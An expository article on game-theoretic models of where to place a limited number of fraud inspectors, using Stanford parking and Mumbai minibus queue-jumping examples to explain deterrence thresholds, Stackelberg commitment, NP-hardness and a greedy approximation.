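# Deterring fraud with a limited number of inspectors: models of where to inspect and how users respond

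## The problem: many places to cheat, few inspectors

Parking operators, transit agencies and online marketplaces have more sites and accounts than they can check. Some users break the rules when doing so benefits them, by parking without a permit, riding without a ticket, or selling what the marketplace forbids. Game theorists and economists study where such organisations should place a small number of inspectors when users respond to the placement.

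Commuters who park in Stanford University's lots must buy a permit, priced by type of space. Officers with licence-plate cameras patrol the lots and write a $45 citation for a car without a permit. *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, 2024) uses seven months of records from nine of these lots to study where the officers should go.

Most of the vocabulary comes from their model. The *administrator* places inspectors and levies fines. A *user* decides whether to commit fraud, which at Stanford means parking without a permit. The service is a *platform*, and each place where fraud can happen is a *location*. The administrator has an *inspection budget* of R inspectors, and location l has an *inspection probability* σ<sub>l</sub>, the chance that an inspector visits it in a given period. A user who commits fraud gains a monetary *benefit* d if undetected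 and pays a *fine* k if caught by an inspector.

An administrator with a *payoff objective* tries to prevent as much harm as possible, while one with a *revenue objective* tries to collect as much in fines as possible. At Stanford, the university keeps the permit money and the county sheriff's department gets the fines.

### Splitting two officers among four lots

On any one day an officer is either in a lot or somewhere else. One complete assignment of officers to lots is a *pure strategy*. An administrator can also draw each day's assignment by lottery, and the lottery is a *mixed strategy*. With R officers, at most R lots get a visit on any day, so the average number of lots visited cannot exceed R. That average equals the sum of the inspection probabilities, which gives the budget constraint:

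σ<sub>1</sub> + σ<sub>2</sub> + … + σ<sub>L</sub> ≤ R, with each σ<sub>l</sub> between 0 and 1.

The converse holds too, so an administrator can plan with probabilities alone. Suppose two officers should visit lots A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The administrator lays these probabilities end to end on a line of length 2, so that A covers 0 to 0.8, B covers 0.8 to 1.4, C covers 1.4 to 1.8 and D covers 1.8 to 2. She then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and sends one officer to the lot whose segment contains u and the other to the lot whose segment contains u + 1. No segment is longer than 1, so the officers never go to the same lot. They visit A and B on 40% of days, A and C on 40%, and B and D on 20%, which gives every lot its planned probability.

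This saves a lot of computation, because ten officers can cover fifty lots in about ten billion ways, but fifty probabilities, one for each lot, describe everything that matters to a driver who parks in one lot. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) therefore defines an efficient algorithm as one whose computing time grows polynomially with the number of locations, however many assignments there are.

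The shortcut can fail when inspectors are restricted in where they can go. US air marshals fly tours that must return them to their starting point, so they cannot cover some sets of flights together. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) describes earlier algorithms that computed location probabilities without ensuring that a real lottery could produce them, and adds constraints that guarantee one can. Even when such a lottery exists, location probabilities sometimes provide too little information. In *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024), the chance that an attack goes undetected depends on the whole combination of detector positions.

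### When cheating pays

By the time an officer reaches a parking lot, the driver without a permit has already parked. The driver keeps the benefit d whatever happens, and pays k with probability σ. The expected gain from fraud is therefore

d − σk.

A user who cares only about money cheats when this is positive. Jalota and colleagues also consider commuters who jump the queue for a minibus. An officer at the stand prevents the queue-jumping, so the user enjoys d only when no officer is there, and the expected gain falls to (1 − σ)d − σk. They cover both cases with the expression (1 − βσ)d − σk, where β is the chance that an inspector's presence prevents the fraud, which is 0 for parking and 1 for queue-jumping.

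Suppose there are four equally large lots, one officer, the same $45 fine, and drivers who each save $12 a day (an invented figure) by skipping the permit. Equal shares give each lot σ = 0.25 and an expected fine of $11.25. Every driver then gains 75 cents a day by cheating, so the officer deters nobody. If the administrator instead gives three lots σ = 0.27 and the fourth 0.19, the expected fine in those three lots is $12.15. Their drivers buy permits, and only drivers in the fourth lot still cheat.

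An administrator who wants to maximize revenue would prefer the equal shares, because they let the officer fine a full lot of drivers every day, while the second plan yields fines on only 19% of days. If the officer's presence also prevented the fraud, equal shares would deter everyone, because the expected gain would be 0.75 × $12 − $11.25, a loss of $2.25. The best placement therefore depends on the administrator's goal and on small differences around a break-even probability, the *deterrence threshold*.

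The comparison makes the strong assumptions that the driver knows σ, treats a certain $12 and a gamble worth $12 on average as equivalent, and has no scruples. The economist Gary Becker, who built the best-known model of rational crime, said in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), that scruples keep many people from committing crimes that would be profitable and safe. The simplest fix is to assume that some users always obey and apply the arithmetic to the rest.

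### Public odds, secret schedule

Drivers can weigh σ against d only if they have some idea what σ is. Many of these models therefore assume *commitment*, meaning that the administrator fixes and announces its inspection probabilities before users act, and keeps to them. This makes the interaction a *Stackelberg game*. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) defines this as a game in which a leader commits to a strategy, a fully informed follower chooses a best response, and both receive the payoffs of the original game. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who changed a model of two firms choosing their output simultaneously so that one moved first.

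*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example of why someone might want to move first and reveal their choice. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader gets 1 more from Top than from Bottom, whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the leader therefore plays Top, the follower plays Left, and each gets 1. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If the leader instead commits to a fair coin toss between Top and Bottom, the follower expects 0.5 from either column. By the usual convention, an indifferent follower picks the column that is better for the leader, which here is Right, so the leader averages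 2.5. The convention is fairly harmless here because a slightly higher chance of Bottom would make Right strictly better for the follower.

Under that convention, the power to commit never hurts the leader, because the leader could always commit to the strategy it would have played anyway. A driver, as the follower, needs to know the inspection probabilities but not the administrator's goals. The administrator has the harder job, because it must estimate what users gain from fraud.

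An administrator that cares about the cost of patrols is tempted to break its promise and cancel them once every driver has bought a permit, because they would then find nothing. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel", a randomising device with verifiable odds, that would hold the inspector to the announced probabilities. Without this or some other way to commit to those probabilities, the inspector and the drivers play a different game.

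The administrator announces the odds of inspection but keeps each day's schedule secret. Suppose officers visit a lot on two working days in five. If they choose the days at random, a driver without a permit faces an expected fine of $18 every day, more than the $12 saved by not buying a day permit. If they make the same number of visits but always come on Tuesday and Thursday, the driver buys a permit on those days and parks free on the other three.

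A lottery can also be predictable even when each lot has the correct probability. The two-officer lottery above uses only three of the six possible pairs of lots, so a driver who spots an officer in lot C can infer that the other is in A, and that B and D are safe for the day. Many lotteries produce the same location probabilities, and most algorithms look for one that uses few assignments because it is easier to compute. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) instead proposes the lottery with the greatest entropy, which is the most random one that still gives each location its planned probability. Finding it can be computationally intractable.

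Korzhyk and colleagues doubt that attackers always observe the odds of inspection, since surveillance costs money and some officers work undercover. I think the assumption that users observe the odds is easier to accept for a commuter who uses the same lot every day than for someone planning a single attack.

*Audit Games* (2013) adds a reason from computer security for assuming publicly known inspection odds anyway. An audit scheme, like a cipher, should still work when everyone knows how it operates.

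### Arms control, a parking ticket and airport police

The mathematical study of inspection began with disarmament. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND memorandum, models an inspector who can check only a fixed number of events in a longer series, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The user is a state that is tempted to break the treaty and can count the inspector's visits.

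Von Stengel solved a small version with three periods, one inspection and one intended violation, in which the penalty for a detected violation equals the reward for a successful one. The inspector should inspect with probability 1/4 in each of the first two periods and 1/2 in the third. The last period gets the highest probability because a state that waits may see the inspection used early, after which it can violate safely. In 1966 Michael Maschler added commitment to this kind of game. With commitment, the state obeys while inspections remain and violates once they run out.

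In Dresher's model, the inspector spreads a limited budget over time, with one user and no choice of location. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, treat such sequential problems as a central part of the field, so the field does consider scarcity. But Jalota and colleagues find that applied models of fare collection, parking and pollution typically leave out resource limits. Models with a budget divided between users are rarer still. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* presents one with two inspected parties. The inspector should concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if each extra unit of effort raises the chance of detection by more than the last, and spread the effort over both if each extra unit adds less.

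Becker came to the subject through a parking space. In the 1960s he was driving to Columbia University to examine a student and was running late. He weighed the chance and size of a ticket against the price of a parking lot, and parked illegally. On the walk to the exam he realised that the city must be making the matching calculation. The police "don't want to spend every minute looking", as he put it to Clement (2002), in *Interview with Gary Becker*. He made the problem his first exam question. (He got no ticket, and the student did not do well.)

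*Crime and Punishment* (1974), the reprint of Becker's 1968 article, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Society chooses enforcement and punishment to minimise its total loss, which includes the harm from offences and the cost of catching and punishing offenders. Each type of offence has one overall probability of conviction. Raising that probability costs money, but the model sets no cap on spending. The authority can therefore buy enforcement for as long as it is worth the price, and can trade the probability of conviction against the size of the fine. It does not have to choose which of four lots to leave without an officer.

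That decision is the core of the *security games* of the 2000s. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm introduced the basic method for computing a leader's best commitment. Deployed systems soon followed, including ARMOR, which schedules road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS, which assigns air marshals to flights. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) lists later systems for the US Coast Guard, transit fare inspection and wildlife protection.

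In the standard security game, an administrator (the "defender") covers some of n targets and a single attacker picks one to attack. Extra cover at one target can send the attacker to another, so the defender has to consider all the targets together. In Jalota and colleagues' model, users instead stay where they are and decide only *whether* to cheat, so a driver in lot A doesn't care how often officers visit lot B. Only the shared budget links the locations, and the administrator must choose which ones to bring up to their deterrence thresholds.

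### What the evidence can establish

A theorem establishes what follows from a model's assumptions. Jalota and colleagues prove that, in their model, finding the best placement under a payoff objective is NP-hard, which means no fast general method exists unless P = NP. This result holds however drivers behave in real car parks, so it is not evidence about whether they compare d with σk.

A simulation's results depend on the modeller's assumptions. In their Stanford parking simulation, Jalota and colleagues assumed that every space fills every day and that officers visit each lot at most once a day. In one version, they also inferred a full curve of driver behaviour for each lot and permit type from a single data point, the citation rate at the current inspection probability. Such a simulation can compare two patrol plans under stated assumptions, but its forecast for a very different inspection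 probability depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

Experiments test the behaviour directly. If researchers assign inspection probabilities at random, they can attribute a difference in cheating between the groups to the inspections, allowing for chance. The result may not hold in other settings, however. Becker warned in the 2002 interview that showing something in a laboratory is very different from showing that it matters in the marketplace. Field experiments partly address this concern, for the population and the range of probabilities that they cover.

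Inspection records describe real users with real money at stake, but inspectors mostly find fraud where they look, and they tend to look where they expect it. Simply comparing places with more and fewer inspections could therefore wrongly suggest that inspections cause fraud. Lazzati and Menichini add in *Hot Spot Policing* that when offenders can move, crime in one area may depend on how police are spread over all areas, so comparing areas one by one can mislead. Records are most informative when something unrelated to local crime changes where inspectors go. They cite an example from Argentina, where the authorities posted police at certain sensitive sites after a terrorist attack in 1994. Researchers found a large effect on car theft, with very little sign that the theft had moved elsewhere.

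## How users respond to inspections and fines

Jalota and colleagues' expression for a user's expected gain from fraud also gives the inspection probability at which that user stops cheating.

### From a user's benefit to a threshold

The administrator spreads R inspectors over L locations and charges the same fine k everywhere. The users at each location belong to one or more types. Each type has three parameters: the number of users (Λ), each user's gain from fraud (d), and the total harm from their fraud (p). The administrator decides what counts as harm. For queue-jumping, it could be the total time that queue-jumpers save, since everyone else in the queue loses that time. The benefit d is then the value of the saved time to the queue-jumper. For shared auto-rickshaws in Mumbai, Jalota and colleagues assume a saving of five minutes and an average wage of 240 rupees an hour, which makes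 d 20 rupees on average.

A user who knows σ chooses a probability y of cheating to maximise

y[(1 − βσ)d − σk].

Obeying the rules is worth zero, and the bracket is the expected gain from cheating, where β is again the chance that an inspector's presence prevents the fraud. The cheat pays the fine either way, so a queue-jumper whom an officer stops loses the place in the queue and also pays k. Since y only multiplies the bracket, the user cheats for certain if the bracket is positive and never cheats if it is negative. It equals zero when d = σ(k + βd), so the deterrence threshold is

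σ = d / (k + βd).

The denominator is what an inspection costs a cheat: the fine, plus the benefit if the inspector's presence prevents the fraud.

For parking, β is 0 and the threshold is d/k. Stanford's cheapest permit costs $1.23 a day, its visitor permit costs $35.68, and the fine is $45. An officer needs to visit about one day in 37 to make the cheapest permit worth buying, and about four days in five to make the visitor permit worth buying. With β = 0, fines cannot deter anyone whose benefit exceeds the fine. If the fine were $30, for example, no patrol could make the visitor permit worth buying, because a ticket every day would be cheaper.

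For queue-jumping, β is 1 and the threshold is d/(d + k), which is always below 1. An officer who is always there prevents the user from taking the place in the queue, however much the user values it. When β is between 0 and 1, an inspection that is certain to happen deters only users whose benefit is below k/(1 − β). If inspectors prevent half of the fraud attempted in their presence, that limit is twice the fine.

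*Effects of Police Presence on Speed in a Highway Work Zone* (1992) describes a field test in which a marked police car circulated through roadworks. The share of vehicles approaching the work space at high speed fell by 14% for cars and 32% for trucks. The police slowed some fast drivers and not others, which suggests that β for speeding is between 0 and 1. Cars sped up again after the police left, so their drivers probably reacted more to seeing the police car than to the overall odds of a ticket. Trucks stayed slower for at least an hour, which the model does not account for.

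### Fines and prevented harm at one location

Suppose 40 people at a minibus stand could each gain $30 by jumping the queue. The fine is $90, and the total harm is 25 in whatever units the administrator uses. With β = 1, the threshold is 30/120, or 0.25.

When σ is below 0.25, everyone tries to jump the queue. Each inspection yields 40 fines, so average revenue is $3,600 × σ, which rises from zero to $900 as σ approaches 0.25. Above 0.25 everyone obeys, so revenue drops to zero.

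Prevented harm also rises linearly at first, because an officer who is present stops the queue-jumping that day. It reaches 6.25 just before the threshold, then jumps to 25 because users now also obey on days without an officer. Most of the benefit of inspecting this stand therefore comes from the last small increase in coverage needed to reach the threshold, and further inspections add nothing.

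When a location has several types of user, each type has its own threshold, and those who gain least from fraud stop committing it first. Suppose 60 users gain $10 and 40 gain $30. As the inspection probability σ increases, revenue rises to $900 at σ = 0.10, drops to $360 when the first group starts to obey, rises again to $900 at σ = 0.25, and drops to zero when the second group also obeys. Prevented harm jumps at both thresholds and never falls as σ increases.

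### Half an inspector and three locations

Now suppose the administrator has three such stands and a budget of R = 0.5, which means one inspector who works every other day on average. The fine is still $90 and β is still 1.

| Location | Users | Benefit from fraud | Harm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | $10 | 12 | 0.10 |
| **B** | 40 | $30 | 25 | 0.25 |
| **C** | 40 | $30 | 25 | 0.25 |

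Deterring everyone would take a total inspection probability of 0.60, which is more than the administrator has. To prevent the most harm, it should inspect B and C with probability 0.25 each and never inspect A. This prevents harm of 50 but collects no fines, because users at B and C obey and the administrator doesn't fine users at A.

An administrator who wants revenue starts with A, because each visit there yields 100 fines, compared with 40 at B or C. The administrator raises the inspection probability at A only to 0.10, because a higher one would deter users there from cheating and end the fines. The administrator then assigns 0.25 to B and the remaining 0.15 to C. This plan collects an average of $900 + $900 + $540 = $2,340 per day. Everyone still cheats, and the only harm prevented is what the inspector stops in person, which is 1.2 + 6.25 + 3.75 = 11.2.

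Both administrators use the whole budget and face the same users, but one prevents more than four times as much harm. The gap can be wider with realistic fines. Jalota and colleagues simulated 448 shared-taxi and auto-rickshaw stands in Mumbai and compared a revenue-maximising plan with one designed to prevent harm. The revenue plan achieved about 44% of the other plan's payoff with a fine of 50 rupees, and about 8% with a fine of 500 rupees. A higher fine lowers every threshold, which frees inspectors for other stands. An administrator who cares about harm uses them to deter users at more stands, while a revenue-maximiser uses them to collect more fines. Jalota and colleagues propose contracts that pay a revenue-maximising administrator for the harm it prevents.

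β affects the best plan as well. If inspectors could only punish, the thresholds would rise to 0.11 at A and 0.33 at B and C. The budget would no longer stretch to both B and C, so the administrator should deter A and one of the others, for a total of 37. The leftover 0.06 would prevent nothing, because users below their threshold cheat and an inspector who comes too late cannot stop them.

### Why partial coverage is mostly wasteful

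Jalota and colleagues prove that when each location has a single type of user, there is a harm-minimising plan that covers at most one location partly and gives every other location either exactly its threshold or nothing.

For example, the plan (0.10, 0.20, 0.20) covers B and C only partly. If users obey when they are indifferent between obeying and cheating, those at A obey, while those at B and C cheat and are stopped a fifth of the time. The plan prevents harm of 12 + 5 + 5 = 22. Moving coverage from C to B doesn't change this total at first, because below the thresholds each bit of coverage prevents harm in proportion to the location's p, and p is the same at both. When B reaches 0.25, its users stop cheating and the total jumps to 12 + 25 + 3.75 = 40.75.

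If the two locations had different p, the administrator would gain by moving coverage toward the one with more harm. The move ends when one location runs out of coverage or the other reaches its threshold, which leaves one fewer partly covered location. Repeating this leaves at most one partly covered location. The theorem has the word "some" before "optimal plan" because ties in p can allow other plans that are equally good.

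Choosing which locations to bring up to their thresholds is easy with three locations but can be very hard with hundreds, as the next section explains.

Economists using other methods have also advised concentrating a small force. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2004) argues that when police are few, they should tell drivers where they are posted, because then at least nobody speeds on those roads. When police are plentiful, or the fine is high relative to the benefit from speeding, they should keep their locations secret so that drivers obey the limit everywhere. The three stands behave in much the same way. Spreading R = 0.5 evenly gives each stand 0.17, which deters only the users at A and prevents about 20. Spreading 0.75 evenly would deter everyone. A fine of $115 would also deter everyone with the original budget, if the administrator matched coverage to the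 new thresholds.

Inspectors can also concentrate enforcement in certain periods. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) study police who alternate between ordinary enforcement and short periods of heavy surveillance. They show that random crackdowns can be optimal under various police objectives, and they find support for the theory in Belgian traffic data.

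### What happens exactly at the threshold

A user at the threshold does equally well by cheating or obeying, so any choice is a best response. Jalota and colleagues break the tie in the administrator's favor, assuming that indifferent users cheat if the administrator wants revenue and obey if it wants to prevent harm. This convention is standard in Stackelberg games and ensures that a best plan exists. Without it, an administrator who wanted to prevent harm would need the smallest probability strictly above 0.25, which does not exist.

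Taken literally, though, the convention makes users' behaviour depend on the administrator's motives, which users may not know. The plan (0.10, 0.25, 0.15) leaves users at A and B indifferent between cheating and obeying. It collects $2,340 and prevents 11.2 if they cheat, but collects $540 and prevents 40.75 if they obey.

A real administrator should therefore stay clear of the probabilities at which cheating and complying are equally profitable. With (0.099, 0.249, 0.152), cheating is more profitable than complying everywhere, and the inspector collects about $2,335. With (0.101, 0.251, 0.148), cheating is no longer more profitable at A and B, and the plan prevents 40.7. The two plans' probabilities differ by at most 0.004, so drivers would struggle to tell the plans apart from experience.

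Inspecting slightly above the threshold avoids relying on ties, but it requires spare budget. The plan for B and C uses all of R = 0.5. If the administrator raises B to 0.251, only 0.249 is left for C, where everyone then cheats, and prevented harm falls from 50 to about 31. If users at the threshold can't be relied on to comply, the administrator does better with this budget by deterring A and B, which prevents harm of 40.7. A budget of 0.51 would be enough to deter both B and C, with 0.255 at each.

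Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, found the same kind of failure when a single attacker chooses among targets. Ties are common in these games because algorithms avoid putting more cover on a target than it needs. Guo and colleagues show that when guards must follow fixed schedules, the defender may be unable to make the attacker strictly prefer the desired target by shifting a tiny amount of cover, which is how researchers usually justify assuming that ties break in the defender's favour. In their example, the defender expects a payoff of −1/3 from the standard solution but can secure only about −2/3 by adjusting it slightly. A quite different plan secures almost −1/2.

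*Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that fragile ties are typical in finite two-player games. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's optimal commitment is unique and, if it involves a lottery, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The leader can usually get close to the optimal payoff with a nearby lottery that breaks the tie. But if that lottery is too close to the optimal one, a small mistake by the follower can still greatly reduce the leader's payoff.

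The margin needed depends on how careless users are. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) allows the follower to pick any response whose payoff is within δ of the best one. To deter fraud by such users, the expected loss from cheating must exceed δ, so the inspection probability must exceed (d + δ)/(k + βd). If users at B ignore differences of up to $3, the administrator needs a probability above 33/120, or 0.275, instead of 0.25. At 0.255, cheating costs them 60 cents on average, which many people wouldn't notice.

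### Where the assumptions matter

The administrator needs to know d, and underestimating it is much worse than overestimating it. Suppose the administrator inspects B with probability 0.25 because it believes that users gain $30. If they actually gain $33, the threshold is 0.268 and all of them cheat, so prevented harm falls from 25 to 6.25. If they gain $27, the threshold is 0.231 and the administrator wastes only a little coverage. If it is unsure of d, it should guess high at the locations where it wants to deter cheating.

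This cliff arises partly because the model assumes identical users. Jalota and colleagues extend their results to a continuous range of benefits, and to an administrator who knows only the probability of each user type. In the second case, the administrator treats each possible type as a group of users weighted by its probability and solves the same problem.

Suppose the benefits at B are spread evenly between $20 and $40, with harm spread evenly across the users. At σ = 0.25, half the users obey and the inspector stops a quarter of the fraud by the rest, so prevented harm is about 15.6. A small error in σ now changes how only a few users behave. But deterring everyone requires σ = 0.31, because the administrator has to deter even the user who gains most.

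Jalota and colleagues argue that commuters who use the same stand every day can estimate σ, but thresholds require a precise estimate. Suppose officers visit B on a random 25% of days, and each user counts inspections over 20 working days and treats the observed rate as σ. About 41% of users will see four or fewer inspections and conclude that cheating pays. If the administrator raises σ to 0.30, about 24% will still conclude this.

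Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia prove a more reassuring result in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*. A defender who plans for perfectly informed attackers does almost as well as possible against attackers who gather a reasonable number of observations. But the result is for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Fraud is usually not zero-sum, because a queue-jumper may gain much less than the people behind lose, and an administrator may value a fine differently from the person who pays it.

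The model also assumes that an inspector fines every cheat at the location, which licence-plate cameras make plausible for parking. If officers miss or only warn half of the cheats, the parking threshold doubles because the expected fine per visit halves.

The thresholds also assume risk-neutral users, who care only about average gains. Someone who dislikes risk will give up fraud at a lower inspection probability. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, describes players' attitudes to risky payoffs as an underexplored part of Stackelberg games. The paper's main example is entropic utility, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes according to a parameter θ. Sinha applies it to uncertainty about the environment and averages over the leader's lottery, but it can also describe a user who dislikes the inspection lottery itself. With β = 1, the threshold then becomes

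σ = (1 − e<sup>−θd</sup>) / (e<sup>θk</sup> − e<sup>−θd</sup>),

which approaches d/(d + k) as θ approaches zero. Take θ = 0.01 per dollar, which describes someone who would pay about $4.40 to avoid a coin toss for $30. The threshold at B and C falls from 0.25 to 0.15, and at A from 0.10 to 0.06. The budget of 0.5 would then deter everyone at all three stands, with some to spare. An administrator who wrongly assumes risk neutrality therefore wastes inspectors if users dislike risk, and fails to deter them if they enjoy it.

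Sinha's attackers can also spread their risk over several targets, which the users at B cannot do. In experiments with data from Lobéké National Park, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the defender had to move patrols in response.

The same fine deters some people less than others. In the queue-jumping model, d is the value of the time saved, so a commuter who earns twice the average wage gains twice as much from the same five minutes. With a 500-rupee fine in Mumbai, the threshold is 0.038 for the average earner and 0.074 for the better-paid commuter. Inspections just frequent enough to deter the average earner therefore won't deter the better-paid commuter. Jalota and colleagues note that their methods still work if each location has its own fine, but separate fines don't help when both commuters use the same stand. Their analysis also leaves out penalties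 other than fines, such as prison.

The plan that prevents harm of 50 depends on users staying at their own stands, because it leaves stand A uninspected. If queue-jumpers from B and C could easily use A instead, deterring them at B and C might only move the fraud to A, as discussed in a later section.

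## Computing where to send the inspectors

With three minibus stands, an administrator can find the plan that prevents the most harm by trying all eight combinations of stands to bring up to their thresholds. In each case, any leftover inspection goes to the most harmful of the other stands. Stanford's nine lots would give 512 combinations, which a computer can easily check. The Mumbai simulation has 448 stands, and the number of combinations has 135 digits, so the administrator needs a shortcut.

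### Maximising revenue by sorting

Suppose again that each location has one type of user. A revenue-maximising administrator never inspects a location above its deterrence threshold t<sub>l</sub>. Up to that point, each extra unit of inspection probability brings in the same amount, kΛ<sub>l</sub>, where Λ<sub>l</sub> is the number of users. Jalota and colleagues show that the problem then becomes a linear program:

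maximise k(σ<sub>1</sub>Λ<sub>1</sub> + … + σ<sub>L</sub>Λ<sub>L</sub>), with 0 ≤ σ<sub>l</sub> ≤ t<sub>l</sub> and σ<sub>1</sub> + … + σ<sub>L</sub> ≤ R.

The solution is to sort the locations by number of users, then, starting with the busiest, assign each one inspections up to its threshold until the budget runs out. Any other plan either inspects a quieter location while a busier one is below its threshold, or leaves useful budget unused. Moving a little inspection from the quieter location to the busier one would raise revenue, so the other plan cannot be better. Sorting takes most of the computing time, about L log L steps for L locations.

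A user's benefit from fraud affects how much inspection a location can receive, but not the order in which locations get inspectors. The harm from fraud affects neither.

### Why preventing harm is harder

An administrator who wants to prevent harm cannot simply sort the locations and assign inspectors in that order, because prevented harm jumps at each deterrence threshold. Reaching the thresholds that prevent the most harm for the inspectors used may take more inspectors than are available.

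Computer scientists study a similar choice as the *knapsack problem*, in which a packer chooses which items, each with a weight and a value, to put in a bag of limited capacity. If the packer can cut items up, the problem is a *fractional knapsack* and is easy to solve. The packer takes items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, until the bag is full. *Adversarial Knapsack for Sequential Competitive Resource Allocation* (2025) calls this method Dantzig's algorithm. If items can't be cut up, the problem is a *0-1 knapsack* and is NP-hard.

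Jalota and colleagues describe the inspection problem as a new variant of the knapsack problem. Each location is an item whose weight is its threshold and whose value is the harm from fraud there. A fraction of an item has some value, but less than a proportional share. For example, giving stand B 60% of its threshold prevents only 15% of the harm.

The fine and β determine how large the jump is. Fines make deterrence possible, but they also make the best placement hard to compute. If inspectors prevent fraud in person and there is no fine, the threshold is 1 and prevented harm rises linearly up to full coverage, so the problem is a fractional knapsack. If inspectors can only punish, as in parking, coverage below the threshold prevents nothing, and the problem is exactly a 0-1 knapsack.

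### The proof of hardness

Jalota and colleagues prove NP-hardness by showing that a fast method for placing inspectors would also solve the *partition problem*, which is known to be NP-hard. The partition problem is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly half the list's total.

Take the list 8, 7, 3, 2, whose total is 20. The proof turns it into an inspection problem as follows:

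1. Create one location for each number, and set the harm there equal to the number.
2. Choose the users' benefits so that each threshold is the number divided by 20. The thresholds are then 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. With a $90 fine, for example, a benefit of $60 gives a threshold of 0.40.
3. Set the budget at R = 0.5.
4. Ask whether the administrator can prevent harm of 10, which is half the total.

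Bringing a location up to its threshold always prevents 20 units of harm per unit of inspection, so a budget of 0.5 can prevent at most 10. Partial coverage prevents only 8 units of harm per unit of inspection at the first location, and even less elsewhere. The administrator can therefore reach 10 only by using the whole budget on complete thresholds, and the numbers at those locations must then add up to exactly 10. In this example, the administrator can choose the locations with 8 and 2 or those with 7 and 3.

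With the list 8, 7, 4, 1, no group adds up to 10. The best plan deters users at the locations for 8 and 1, puts the remaining 0.05 into the location for 7, and prevents 9.35. The same construction works for any list, so the best inspection plan always reveals the answer to the partition problem. (The published proof also includes an extra location with a threshold just above the budget, which this argument doesn't need.)

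NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Partition problems are difficult only when the numbers have many digits. When the numbers are small, a computer can list every total that some group of them can reach. An administrator who knows users' benefits only roughly doesn't need thresholds with many digits, so the problem is easier in practice than the theorem might suggest.

### A greedy method

Jalota and colleagues propose a fast approximate method that borrows from the fractional knapsack. The administrator ranks locations by how much harm a unit of inspection prevents when the location gets its full threshold, and fills them in that order. With R = 0.5, the three stands come out like this:

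| Location | Harm | Threshold | Harm prevented per unit of inspection | Coverage | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 12 | 0.10 | 120 | 0.10 | 12 |
| **B** | 25 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| **C** | 25 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.15 | 3.75 |

The total prevented is 40.75, while the best plan skips A and prevents 50. A offers the best value per unit of inspection, but the 0.10 used there leaves too little to deter anyone at C.

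The full method has two safeguards against much worse results. One is to compare the greedy plan with the best plan that spends the whole budget on a single location, and use whichever prevents more harm. Suppose the budget is 0.10, a small location has threshold 0.01 and harm 10, and a large one has threshold 0.10 and harm 90. The small location ranks first, which leaves 0.09, just short of the large one's threshold. The greedy plan therefore prevents only 18.1 of the harm, while spending the whole budget on the large location prevents 90.

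The other safeguard applies when a location's threshold exceeds the whole budget. The administrator then ranks that location by the harm that the whole budget would prevent there, per unit of inspection. Suppose the budget is still 0.10, one location has threshold 0.20 and harm 100, and ten others each have threshold 0.01 and harm 4. Inspecting the first location at its full threshold would prevent 500 per unit of inspection, compared with 400 at the others. But the budget covers only half that threshold, and using all of it there would prevent just 10, or 100 per unit. The administrator therefore ranks the first location last and deters everyone at the other ten, which prevents 40.

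### Why the result is at least half the optimum

The method always prevents at least half as much harm as the best plan. Suppose partial coverage prevented a proportional share of the harm, so that covering 60% of C's threshold prevented 60% of the harm there. Every plan would then prevent at least as much harm as it really does, so the best total under this assumption is at least the true optimum. Finding that total is a fractional knapsack problem, and filling locations in order solves it exactly. For the three stands, the total is 12 + 25 + 15 = 52.

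This total is always the harm at the locations that the greedy plan fills plus a share of the harm at the location where the budget runs out. The greedy plan prevents the first part, and spending the whole budget on that last location prevents at least the second. Together the two plans prevent at least as much harm as the true optimum, so the better one prevents at least half as much.

The argument also lets an administrator check a particular plan without knowing the optimum. The greedy plan for the three stands prevents 40.75, and no plan can prevent more than 52, so it achieves at least 78% of what is possible. (The true figure is 81.5%.)

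The greedy plan can prevent little more than half as much harm as the best plan. Suppose the budget is 0.10, one location has threshold 0.051 and harm 52, and two others each have threshold 0.05 and harm 50. The first location ranks slightly higher, so the greedy plan brings it up to its threshold and has 0.049 left, slightly too little to reach the threshold at either of the others. The greedy plan prevents 54.45 in total, while the best plan deters users at the other two locations and prevents 100.

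### One more inspector

The greedy plan falls short of the generous total only because it leaves one location partly covered. With enough extra budget to cover that location fully, it prevents at least the generous total, and so at least the true optimum for the original budget. Jalota and colleagues note that the administrator needs only as much extra inspection as the largest threshold. No threshold exceeds 1 in the queue-jumping model, so one more inspector is always enough.

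They compare this to a result in auction theory by Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer, in which one extra bidder is worth more to a seller than the best possible auction rules. They similarly advise administrators to recruit one more inspector and use the greedy method instead of putting effort into computing the best plan.

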